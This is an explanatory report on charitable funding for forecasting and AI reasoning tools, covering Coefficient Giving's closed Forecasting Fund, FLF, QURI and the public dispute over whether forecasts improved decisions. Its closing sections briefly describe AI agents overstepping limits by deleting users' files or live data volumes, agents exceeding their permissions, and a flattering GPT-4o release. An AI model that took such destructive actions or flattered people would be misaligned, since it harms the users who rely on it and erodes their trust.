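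IARPA's research programmes end after a few years, and other organisations have to take up the results. Good Judgment, the company that now disputes AI's parity with superforecasters, grew out of the team that won an IARPA forecasting tournament. A classified prediction market for US intelligence staff ran until 2020, the year the British government started its own internal forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar. Another platform, INFER, produced forecasts for government officials and was based at ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory. The charity Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) helped pay for this work through funding to ARLIS.

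### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund, a charity that depended on money from the people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and listed "epistemic institutions" among its interests. That autumn, Sempere noted in his newsletter, *Forecasting*, that the fund was offering more than $1 million in prizes to anyone who could change its probability estimates about the timing and dangers of advanced AI.

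FTX went bankrupt that November and the fund's staff resigned. The headline of Sempere's newsletter for November and December, published in January 2023, included "no FTX forecasting money ever again". Organisations that had planned around the money lost it for reasons unrelated to how useful the grants were.

It also left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy. In March 2023 Sempere paused his newsletter, saying that he wasn't paid enough and didn't "want to antagonize Open Philanthropy prematurely". He started writing again a year later. One writer's remark is thin evidence, but in a small field the people best placed to criticise a funder may need its grants.

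### Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 to reflect its work with many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025), had been paying for forecasting since at least 2019, at first through its AI governance team. Longterm Wiki, an independent website, has copied some of the grant records. Its page *Forecasting Research Institute* lists two grants to the institute, totalling $6,305,675 over three years, to build a forecasting platform and test forecasting methods. Tetlock was the institute's chief scientist, so Open Philanthropy was continuing work that IARPA had started.

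Open Philanthropy gave Metaculus $5.5 million in May 2022, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus* (2026). It hoped that a better platform would help it and its grantees plan for extreme risks from AI and engineered diseases. Longterm Wiki's *Sage* lists a $550,000 grant in May 2024 for tools that include Fatebook, which lets people record predictions and see how well calibrated they are.

On 19 February 2024, Open Philanthropy made forecasting an official focus area with two full-time staff. The programme's main goal was to improve high-stakes decisions, according to *New Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024). Tereick planned to support both accurate forecasts and efforts to get officials to use them, and said the team was still unsure which kind of project was most promising. The team also managed forecasting inside Open Philanthropy, where grantmakers often predicted the results of the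 grants they approved.

The programme says it made over 30 grants totalling $50 million, or about $1.6 million each on average. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* put its 2025 grants at $15.9 million. If both figures are right, the programme gave nearly a third of its money in the last full year before it closed.

The post estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of helping others, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. This total is less reliable, because the post listed the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, among organisations that had received millions, and someone from the centre replied that it had not, and that most of its income came from paid projects. Another commenter put AI-related donations for forecasting at perhaps $10 million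 a year, but reached that figure only by counting work such as METR's tests of AI models. The totals vary partly because people disagree about what counts as forecasting.

Coefficient Giving says the fund supported four kinds of work: platforms and practical tools, including AI tools; research on methods; tournaments on questions related to its other grants; and projects to promote forecasting in important decisions. The Forecasting Research Institute is an example of what such funding can produce. It built ForecastBench and ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts estimated the chances of global catastrophes and tried to change one another's minds. It also runs a panel of experts who make repeated forecasts about AI, so that outsiders can learn whose expectations to trust.

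### The call for AI projects

The programme's largest commitment to AI was its call for proposals on forecasting and sound reasoning, which closed on 6 February 2026. Coefficient Giving planned to award $8–10 million, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years. At an average of $550,000, the money would have paid for 15 to 18 projects.

In the forecasting half, applicants could propose systems that produce probabilities, but also software that builds a quantitative model from a written description, writes large numbers of new questions for training AI forecasters, or develops scenarios for planners. For the reasoning half, Coefficient Giving suggested "fact-tracers", which follow a common claim back through its citations to the original source, and a program that reads a debate and proposes bets the two sides could make. Proposing bets could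 help people who have argued for years without noticing that they expect the same things to happen.

Coefficient Giving was more confident about forecasting than about reasoning and expected to fund more forecasting projects. The reasoning category included research on whether models are calibrated, consistent or honest about their own reasons. Even if the call had gone ahead in full, this research would probably have received less than half of the money. A 30 percent share of $10 million, for example, would have been $3 million.

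The call favoured nonprofits and required companies to meet a higher standard. This makes sense for a charity that doesn't want to fund work investors would finance anyway, although Coefficient Giving didn't give this reason. But a test of an AI model's calibration has the most effect if developers use it, and a nonprofit may find it harder to get a developer's attention than a company that already sells to that developer. Applicants could strengthen their case with evidence that important decision-makers wanted the project.

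### The closure of the fund

On 25 February, 19 days after the application deadline, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund. It would still evaluate the proposals it had received but expected to fund fewer than planned. It had told applicants to expect an answer in six to eight weeks, which meant between 20 March and 3 April for those who applied on the last day. The fund became inactive on 30 March, a little over two years after forecasting had become a focus area.

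Coefficient Giving has not published a list of the awards it made under the call, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $8–10 million it spent or what share went to judgment in models. It also hasn't publicly explained the closure, and the fund's page gives only the date. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published on 12 March, after the closure was announced but before it took effect, does not mention it.

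Judging by the letter, a shortage of money is an unlikely explanation. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, its highest total ever, and nearly every fund had a larger budget for 2026. The $15.9 million for forecasting was about 1.6 percent of that billion.

Several other explanations fit the public information, but Coefficient Giving has confirmed none of them. One is that general AI models might soon match superforecasters anyway, which would reduce the value of paying for better AI forecasters. But Coefficient Giving had already predicted this in the call, so something else must have changed or someone must have given the point more weight.

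A change of priorities is more plausible. According to the letter, Coefficient Giving's leaders had recently been paying much more attention to the possibility that extremely capable AI would arrive soon. The letter also says that grantmakers' time is scarce and that the organisation has traditionally tried to move money to wherever an extra dollar does the most good. On that principle, a worthwhile fund can lose its budget to a better one. The letter adds that AI has passed benchmarks much faster than most superforecasters or experts predicted, which probably weakened the case for relying on their forecasts of AI. Some people in the field also doubted that the grants had led to better decisions.

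Coefficient Giving continues to make what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. A panel that predicts AI progress fits that fund more easily than a general-purpose tool for estimating uncertain quantities, which has to compete with projects that deal with AI risk directly. One commenter on the Forum post thought the change would make forecasting grants more useful, since they would presumably have to meet the same criteria as the other grants in each fund. The post's author welcomed the closure but still expected Coefficient Giving to spend at least $5 million on forecasting in 2026 or 2027.

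### The Future of Life Foundation

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), which helps people start new organisations, has concentrated on AI tools for people. Its 12-week *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* ran from 14 July to 3 October 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area and offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000, advice from experts and a shared office. Fellows were to plan and build prototypes of tools that help people understand complicated situations and coordinate with one another, then present their work to possible funders, including FLF.

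FLF argued that AI might change the world so fast that leaders would misunderstand events or fail to agree on what to do. Its fellowship therefore aimed to use AI to improve human judgment. FLF wasn't asking for safer agents, although a tool for checking plans, if someone had built one, could also have helped agents that make mistakes such as deleting their users' files.

The announcement doesn't give the number of fellows FLF planned to take. Every ten fellows would have cost $250,000 to $500,000 in stipends, plus the office and staff. The best public evidence on how many projects lasted is an informal reply, apparently from the organisers, in the comments on Forethought's newsletter. According to the reply, "several" projects from the 2025 group were continuing, in several cases with FLF's support, and FLF was considering further fellowships but hadn't decided. That is encouraging for such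 a short programme, but continued support from the original funder isn't evidence that anyone else wants the projects.

In 2026 FLF tried paying for results with a competition worth roughly $200,000. *Lab leaks, black holes, and eggs* asked for methods that would help someone reason about a difficult case, with entries due by 19 July. FLF wanted to know whether a method would work on other cases, whether it would improve as AI improved, and whether teams could build on one another's work. The last two criteria are a sensible response to the worry that the next generation of models will make today's tools obsolete.

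FLF estimated a 75 percent chance that an entry winning $50,000 would also lead to an offer of further paid work. The budget could cover at most four such prizes, so FLF would have expected to make about three offers at most. FLF made the estimate before seeing the entries, so it reflects FLF's intentions and isn't evidence that the competition produced useful methods.

A prize shifts risk from the funder to the entrants. If 40 teams each put $10,000 worth of work into their entries, they spend a total of $400,000 competing for $200,000. FLF sees many approaches cheaply, but people who can't afford to work without pay may not enter. The funder bears the risk of a fellowship, because it pays whether or not the work produces anything useful.

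### QURI

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit, shows how hard it can be to keep a tool going after the first grants. Ozzie Gooen started it in 2019 to make software for researchers, mainly those in the effective altruism movement. Over about seven years, QURI maintained the estimation tool Guesstimate, created the programming language Squiggle and a website for sharing Squiggle models, built RoastMyPost, an AI tool for reviewing documents, and published more than 90 posts.

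Guesstimate and Squiggle let people calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a user is 90 percent confident that an outage will last 10 to 40 hours, and 90 percent confident that it will cost $1,000 to $4,000 an hour. To estimate the total cost, the software draws thousands of random values for each quantity, multiplies them in pairs, and reports the spread of the results. If the two quantities are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90 percent range for the total is about $15,000 to $107,000. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends would give $10,000 to $160,000, which is too wide because both quantities are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction at once.

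Gooen considered turning the tools into a business and decided against it. He thought the market was small and that reaching a large one would probably mean building something else. He doubted that Squiggle was valuable enough for a large company, especially as AI models became better at the same work. He also mainly wanted to help altruistic researchers, which he found much more motivating than selling to corporations. Elicit found paying customers only after it moved from forecasts to searching academic papers, which supports his view of the market.

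In 2026 QURI went into maintenance mode. It will keep its main software running but won't develop new software or do new research, and it has no full-time employees. Gooen left for a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind, where he expected to do more good. He had felt short of computing power at QURI and had become more worried that powerful AI would arrive soon. Guesstimate, Squiggle's website and RoastMyPost are still available, and QURI has enough money for at least four years of basic upkeep. It is shutting down two older projects that had already stopped working.

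QURI usually asked donors for well under $1 million at a time, year after year, and Gooen found even that difficult. He observed that the FTX Future Fund and Coefficient Giving's forecasting programme had both taken an interest in such work and then closed fairly quickly. Donors who have made money at AI companies might replace them, but he hadn't yet seen that happen.

People leave such projects for the good they could do elsewhere as well as for money. Gooen gave the good he could do as his reason for leaving, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive has a similar problem with recruitment. He writes that some of the people he wants to hire consider safety work at a large AI company about as valuable as grantmaking, and that they could earn millions of dollars a year there. By comparison, FLF's stipends work out at $108,000 to $217,000 a year.

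### Smaller funders and the end of the Long-Term Future Fund

Several other donors pay for small projects in this area. The Foresight Institute, which supported QURI, funds work on AI for understanding and truth-seeking, among other subjects. In 2025 the Cosmos Institute, which promotes a philosophical approach to AI, announced a $1 million grant programme for truth-seeking AI with the free-speech organisation FIRE. Such small grants can pay for a prototype but not for a team to maintain it for years.

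The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another of QURI's supporters, developed an unusual method for dividing money among projects. Evaluators rank the applications, and each donor decides how much to rely on each evaluator. Donors who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For example, if one donor is giving away $10 million and another $5 million, they pay $200,000 and $100,000 towards a project that needs $300,000. Donors have distributed more than $100 million this way, but only part of it went to work related to forecasting or reasoning.

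The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made grants since 2017 and also supported QURI, is closing for reasons unrelated to forecasting. According to *Closing the LTFF*, its managers wanted to work on other things, and many other funders had begun to make grants for AI safety. Some of the grants that most excited the managers, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, were also legally complicated for the fund's host charity.

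The old managers will direct up to three quarters of the remaining money, mainly through a new grant round called Lightcone Commons, which uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method. The rest will start the Transformative AI Fund, a successor with a new team. The old fund could in principle support anything that improved the long-term future, whereas the new one supports early-stage projects that reduce risks from powerful AI or deal with its other consequences. Small teams and individuals can still apply at any time, but anyone proposing another tool like Guesstimate would probably have to explain how it relates to AI.

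| Programme | Dates | Money | Aim | Output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IARPA tournament | 2011–2015 | Government contracts | Better human forecasts | Training and team methods; superforecasters | Ended |
| IARPA hybrid competition | From 2017 | Government contracts | Combining people and models | SAGE and rival systems | Ended |
| IARPA REASON | From 2023 | Government contracts | Better-argued intelligence reports | Software that comments on drafts | Research programme |
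| FTX Future Fund | 2022 | Over $1 million offered in AI forecasting prizes | Included better epistemic institutions | Grants and a prize contest | Collapsed in November 2022 |
| Coefficient Giving's forecasting programme | Focus area from 2024 | $50 million, by its own count | Better high-stakes decisions | Over 30 grants for platforms, research and tournaments | Fund closed 30 March 2026; some grants continue elsewhere |
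| Coefficient Giving's AI call | Closed to applicants February 2026 | $8–10 million planned | AI forecasting and sound reasoning | No public list of awards | Fewer awards than planned |
| FLF fellowship | July–October 2025 | $25,000–50,000 per fellow | AI tools for reasoning and coordination | Prototypes; "several" projects continuing | Future rounds undecided |
| FLF competition | Entries due July 2026 | About $200,000 | Methods for reasoning about hard cases | Competition entries | Closed to entries |
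| QURI | From 2019 | Usually sought well under $1 million at a time | Software for estimation | Squiggle, RoastMyPost and over 90 posts | Maintenance only |
| Long-Term Future Fund | From 2017 | Grants across many subjects | A better long-term future | Small grants, including to QURI | Closing; narrower successor open |

### The money by purpose and scale

Most of the philanthropic money that outsiders can trace went to human forecasting. The grants to the Forecasting Research Institute, Metaculus and Sage come to $12.4 million, about a quarter of Coefficient Giving's total, and all were mainly for helping people forecast. The distinction between funding human and AI forecasting has since become less clear, because Metaculus and the institute now test AI forecasters too. Questions written for human forecasters can also be used to train AI forecasters.

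Far less money can be clearly traced to AI tools for people. This category includes FLF's fellowship and competition and the larger part of Coefficient Giving's call. FLF's competition budget was less than 4% of a single grant to Metaculus. The only identifiable programme for judgment inside models is the smaller part of Coefficient Giving's call, and nobody outside Coefficient Giving knows how much of that part survived.

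All these sums are tiny compared with what developers spend. Anthropic alone spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $49 million a day. The $50 million that Coefficient Giving's forecasting programme gave away in its whole existence would have covered roughly one day of that spending, and the full $10 million for the call would have covered about five hours.

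For much less than $10 million, a charity can build a good test that every developer can use, though $10 million wouldn't be enough to train a rival to Claude. The Forecasting Research Institute's two early grants cost about $2.1 million a year. Tools are harder to support because they need users and upkeep for as long as they exist, and donors who pay to start something often don't want to pay to maintain it.

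Developers may also spend more on judgment than all charities combined, without reporting it separately. If Anthropic spent 1 percent of its computing budget on making Claude better calibrated and more careful, that would be about $180 million a year. The actual share could be higher or lower.

Some charitable money for judgment in models probably comes from programmes not labelled as forecasting. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team increased its grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 projects. A study of why agents exceed their permissions, or of how to train a model to stop when it is unsure, would fit better there than in a forecasting fund. If only 5 percent of the team's 2025 grants went to such work, that would be nearly $8 million, about the lower figure planned for the whole call. Closing the Forecasting Fund therefore hurt people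 who build forecasting platforms and reasoning tools more than it hurt researchers who want AI agents to be more careful.

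## Whether the funded work changed decisions

Coefficient Giving's forecasting programme aimed to improve high-stakes decisions. To succeed, it needed accurate forecasts that led officials or executives to make better choices than they otherwise would have. In 2026, after the fund closed, people who make, sell and pay for forecasts argued in public about whether this had happened. Most of them had a personal interest in the answer, and outsiders can't check much of what they said.

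### The argument for stopping

In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Marcus Abramovitch argued that donors had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and couldn't point to demonstrably better decisions about anything they ultimately care about. In other causes, he could point to hens living outside cages and to about 200,000 lives saved by the Against Malaria Foundation. Abramovitch was for about a year the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, and he noted that he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

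He also argued that donors' spending suggested forecasts were not very useful. If they were, he reasoned, most of the money would go to teams of forecasters or to subsidies for markets on important questions, but it went mostly to platforms and tools. His explanation is that forecasting is an enjoyable game that became part of the culture of effective altruism. One critic objected to the comparison with hens and malaria, because forecasting grants mostly compete with other work on AI and catastrophic risk, where results are also hard to show.

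Donors sometimes defend such spending as hits-based giving, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. Abramovitch replies that a donor who gives this way has to stop when the successes don't come. The strength of his argument depends on how visible a success would be. Let *h* be the chance, before any results, that the grants would produce a large success, and *v* the chance that outsiders would have noticed it by now. If they haven't noticed one, the chance that it exists is

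*h*(1 − *v*)/(1 − *hv*).

If the funded work had a 10 percent chance of success at the start, and a success would have an 80 percent chance of being visible by now, then seeing none lowers the chance that the work succeeded to about 2 percent. If a success would have only a 30 percent chance of being visible, the chance that the work succeeded is still about 7 percent. Abramovitch thinks a success would be easy to see by now, while his main critic thinks much of the benefit is confidential or still to come.

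### Checking the $100 million

Abramovitch told a commenter that he had added up totals from the funder's spreadsheets. Public records support about half of his figure. In 2025 Open Philanthropy counted 31 forecasting grants worth more than $44 million, and the programme later counted $50 million. The table compares his description of five recipients with grants listed by Open Philanthropy and in *Showing grants tagged "Forecasting"* by Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants.

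| Recipient | Abramovitch's description | Listed grants |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Tens of millions | $16.8 million |
| Metaculus | Millions a year | $11.9 million |
| Sage | Millions | $0.55 million |
| Good Judgment | Millions | $0.46 million |
| Swift Centre | Millions | $0.2 million |

Abramovitch was roughly right about the two largest recipients and too high on the others. The figure for Good Judgment covers three grants that Open Philanthropy made to the company, but he named the earlier Good Judgment Project, which got most of its money from IARPA. The Forecasting Research Institute's total includes $10.08 million awarded in February 2025, which Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* describes as two grants over three years. Including later awards like this one, the institute and Metaculus together received $28.7 million, well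 over twice the $11.8 million of their first large grants.

The other half of the $100 million would have to come from other donors and from investments. Abramovitch counts money that people in effective altruism invested in Manifold, though the investors may get it back. A staff member at Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity, says it has also made many forecasting grants. Abramovitch's total could be right if forecasting is defined broadly. His argument hardly depends on the exact figure, because $50 million would also be badly spent if it improved no decisions.

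### What the Forecasting Research Institute can show

Josh Rosenberg, the institute's co-founder and chief executive, wrote a long reply and declared his interest at the start. He said the institute had advised senior US national security officials and informed decisions about AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company needs as its models become more capable. He could give few details of either, but later explained that the AI work mostly assessed biological and cyber risks and the safeguards against them.

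These claims are some evidence, since Rosenberg would risk his reputation with funders by inventing them. But a speaker may sincerely believe that a briefing informed a decision when the official simply carried on as planned. A forecast can also make a decision worse. The median superforecaster in the institute's 2022 tournament gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100. One commenter, who cited the figure as 1 percent, thought even that was absurdly low and that the institute's advice had plausibly made the companies' policies worse. Rosenberg replied that superforecasters and subject experts had so far mostly agreed about the biological and cyber risks.

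The institute shows its case studies to its funders and asks them to assess the results, so Coefficient Giving probably knows more than the public. Its actions are mixed evidence of what it concluded, since it closed the fund but still makes some forecasting grants. It could learn more by sending a reviewer, sworn to secrecy, to ask the officials what they would have done without the forecast. Because memory is unreliable on such points, it would be better to have officials write down their intended choice before and after they see a forecast.

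Rosenberg's best public example is a call for proposals for better AI benchmarks. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected models to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years. The tournament also found that progress on those benchmarks wouldn't settle the main disagreements about AI's impact. People at Coefficient Giving told the institute that these findings had helped inspire the call, and the published call cites the tournament. The decision to issue it matters for AI judgment because benchmarks give developers a target. But the institute's own funder made that decision, and it already liked forecasting and might have issued the call anyway. Good Ventures also lists a $100,000 grant to the institute for a forecasting benchmark, made under a call for tests of AI agents, which may have been the same call.

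Rosenberg compares his institute with think tanks and with public sources of data such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are spread widely and hard to measure. The comparison fits the institute's work but doesn't supply the missing evidence, and Rosenberg finds most evaluations of think tanks disappointing. He also notes that the International AI Safety Report and major newspapers have cited the institute's research. Citations show that people read the forecasts, and some readers may have acted on them.

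Another commenter thought the reply depended almost entirely on its AI examples, so forecasting should have to compete with other AI safety grants. Rosenberg broadly accepted the comparison. Coefficient Giving had already made such competition more likely by closing its Forecasting Fund.

He also conceded that superforecasters and typical experts had often underestimated AI progress. An agency that planned around their forecasts could have prepared too late. Rosenberg thinks documenting these errors is useful, but identifying the forecasters worth trusting would be much more useful. His institute is trying to do that with its panel of AI experts. He said the impact of forecasting research was far from what he had long hoped for.

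### Forecasts that leaders ignored

Adam Siegel thinks Abramovitch is mostly right about the results but wrong about the cause. Siegel founded Inkling Markets in 2006 and Cultivate Labs in 2014, and the companies have provided forecasting services to more than 150 businesses, government agencies and think tanks. By his count, no client cancelled because the forecasts were too inaccurate. Clients left because too few employees took part or because leaders didn't use the forecasts, and employees who saw their forecasts go unused had less reason to take part.

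According to Siegel, organisations ignored strikingly accurate forecasts of product demand, launch dates and budget overruns. Acting on them would have required someone to admit a mistake or give up some control. Suppose a director has promised a June launch, and the staff's forecast gives an 80 percent chance of missing it. Announcing a delay would cost the firm $1 million, and missing the date would cost $3 million. Going ahead has an expected cost of $2.4 million, so the firm should announce the delay. But if the director would lose a promotion by either announcing a delay or missing the date, going ahead offers the only chance of getting it, at 20 percent.

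Siegel sells these services, so he has an interest in blaming the customer. He wants donors to pay for getting forecasts into decisions, and his team now does a version of that work by placing forecasts inside a broader analysis of a few plausible futures. He also compiled the count himself. A client who found the forecasts uninformative might have politely said that the leadership wasn't using them, and employees may skip a forecasting exercise because its questions don't matter.

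Academic research supports part of his account. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz (2015) studied internal markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed company. The markets' forecasts had a mean squared error as much as 25 percent lower than those of the companies' experts. Cowgill had helped start Google's market, so he wasn't a complete outsider. The results make it less likely that managers ignored such markets because they were inaccurate, but the study didn't measure whether any manager made a better decision.

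The evidence from intelligence agencies has the same limitation. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner, 2018) found that the US agencies' internal market was more accurate than their written reports. Readers had to estimate the probabilities the reports implied, and the psychologist David Mandel replied in 2019 that it was too soon to tell which was more accurate. Even if the market was more accurate, it still closed in 2020.

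Siegel adds that reaching government officials is expensive because a forecasting company needs former senior officials to make introductions, and contracting can then take months or prove impossible. He wrote that an $8 million grant is smaller than it sounds, given these costs. He may have had in mind Open Philanthropy's *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security — Forecasting Platforms*, which records a grant of $7,993,780 over two years for two platforms to help answer policymakers' questions.

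Some organisations want forecasts. The Swift Centre gets most of its income from paid projects, and someone who works at the centre said it was advising a British minister's team on a central policy. The centre has an interest in saying so, but its clients' payments are better evidence of demand than attendance at a free briefing.

The economist Eva Vivalt, who works on the Social Science Prediction Platform, described a use that is easier to trace. The platform collects forecasts of research results, and she uses such forecasts to decide how large an experiment should be. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations at the usual significance level, an experiment needs roughly 16/*d*² people in each of two groups. The researcher therefore needs about 400 people per group if forecasters expect an effect of 0.2, and about 1,600 if they expect 0.1.

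Abramovitch suggested that asking three smart people would often be more useful than a crowd. Vivalt replied that asking three smart people is itself forecasting, and that research shows how to do it better. In her team's work, averaging forecasts cut the mean squared error by about 60 percent, and further adjustments cut the remaining error by about 60 percent, leaving about 16 percent of the original. She isn't paid for her work on the platform, but she chose it because she believes in it. She is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, which would be better evidence than anything else in the dispute.

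### What a funder should do under each diagnosis

Suppose an agency gets 100 forecasts a year. Ten of them would each save it $100,000 if its leaders acted on them, but the leaders act on only 5 percent of forecasts, so the expected saving is $50,000 a year. Improving accuracy so that twelve forecasts were useful would add $10,000, while getting leaders to act on 10 percent of forecasts would add $50,000.

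If Abramovitch is right, there are almost no useful forecasts, and funders should stop paying for both accuracy and adoption. Siegel's view implies that they should stop paying for more accuracy but study the few organisations that do use forecasts. He also wants leaders to agree in advance how a forecast will change a decision. The director in the launch example might promise in January to announce a delay if the April forecast puts the chance of missing June above 50 percent. Colleagues would then notice if the director broke the promise.

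Abramovitch doubts that forecasting only needs better distribution. He compared that argument to a start-up blaming its failure on weak marketing, and pointed out that chatbots spread very quickly with little persuasion. A critic answered that seat belts and childproof medicine caps also needed a push before people adopted them. But seat belts protect the people who wear them, whereas a forecast may help the firm and hurt the manager who uses it. A funder who wants managers to use forecasts will therefore probably need to change the rules those managers work under.

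Rosenberg thinks much of the value has yet to appear, and says that most efforts to make forecasts directly useful to decision-makers began in the last few years. This gives a funder a reason to wait, but the same argument could be made every year, so the funder should agree on a deadline and a test in advance. Vivalt offered such a test, saying she would count it as evidence for Abramovitch's view if economists' use of forecasts had not increased after a year.

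*Forecasting is not overrated and it's probably funded* argues that whatever money it took to start Metaculus and Manifold had an enormous return, but that tens of millions of dollars more probably wouldn't. It points out that tens of thousands of people get information from the two sites every day. As with citations, this counts readers but doesn't show what they did with the information.

### Whether cheap AI forecasts remove the obstacle

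At $10,000 each, 100 human forecasts would cost the agency $1 million, 20 times the expected saving. At the $8 each that Scott Alexander paid FutureSearch, 100 AI forecasts would cost $800, so the agency would gain even if its leaders ignored 95 percent of them. AI forecasters also solve one of Siegel's two problems, because they don't need hundreds of employees to take part.

Leaders' reluctance is harder to remove, and the best reason for hope is that AI forecasts can be private. Rosenberg expects policy researchers to give AI forecasters confidential documents and ask about the exact choice they face. A director could do this before promising a June launch, when changing the plan would be easy and would embarrass nobody. But a director can also ignore a forecast that no one else has seen, or reword the question until the answer is convenient. Siegel wants to make it politically damaging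 to ignore a forecast, which requires other people to know about it.

Staff who get their forecasts from an AI system could also miss the most useful part of the exercise. The Founders Pledge staff member had investigated a grant for a forecasting practice at a security think tank. Most of the people interviewed saw good forecasts almost as a by-product, and valued writing clear questions, finding disagreements and breaking an argument into parts. An AI system can do some of this in its explanation, but the staff won't have debated the question among themselves.

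Open Philanthropy's *Mantic AI Forecasting Research* records a $610,000 grant for research to improve language models' forecasting and apply it to AI governance. Mantic has since raised far more from investors, who might have paid for the research on accuracy anyway. They had less reason to finance the application to governance, where the buyer can't trade on the forecasts.

### Agents and the people who set their goals

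Vivalt suggested that if people don't use forecasts as much as they should, language models may be more likely to use them in their own work. An AI agent doesn't risk losing a promotion when it changes its plan. A developer can also commit in advance to acting on a forecast by writing a rule into software, such as one that blocks any deletion when the estimated chance that the data are live is above 0.01 percent. If the agent has no control over the block, it can't abandon the rule as easily as an executive can.

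But the people who train and deploy agents have careers and sales targets. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update despite the doubts of some expert testers. Siegel's clients similarly went ahead despite unwelcome forecasts. Training that rewards an agent only for finishing jobs can also give it the director's incentives.

A customer may also turn off an agent's restraint even when it saves money. Suppose a firm runs 2,000 jobs a month, and its agent stops to ask a question in 100 of them, at a cost of $5 each. If the questions prevent one $50,000 accident every two years, they save about $2,080 a month on average and cost $500. But the manager's monthly reports include only the $500, because a prevented accident leaves no loss to record.

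Developers can at least measure whether an agent uses a forecast, because they can give it the same decision thousands of times. They could run 1,000 trial jobs with a live storage volume, then repeat them with an accurate estimate of the danger. If the agent deleted the volume in 50 jobs without the estimate and 40 with it, better forecasts would prevent only a fifth of the deletions, and the money would be better spent on changing the agent's rewards and permissions. If deletions fell from 50 to 5, the money would be better spent on forecasting. At $1 a job, the price assumed for an insurer's audit, the test would cost $2,000.
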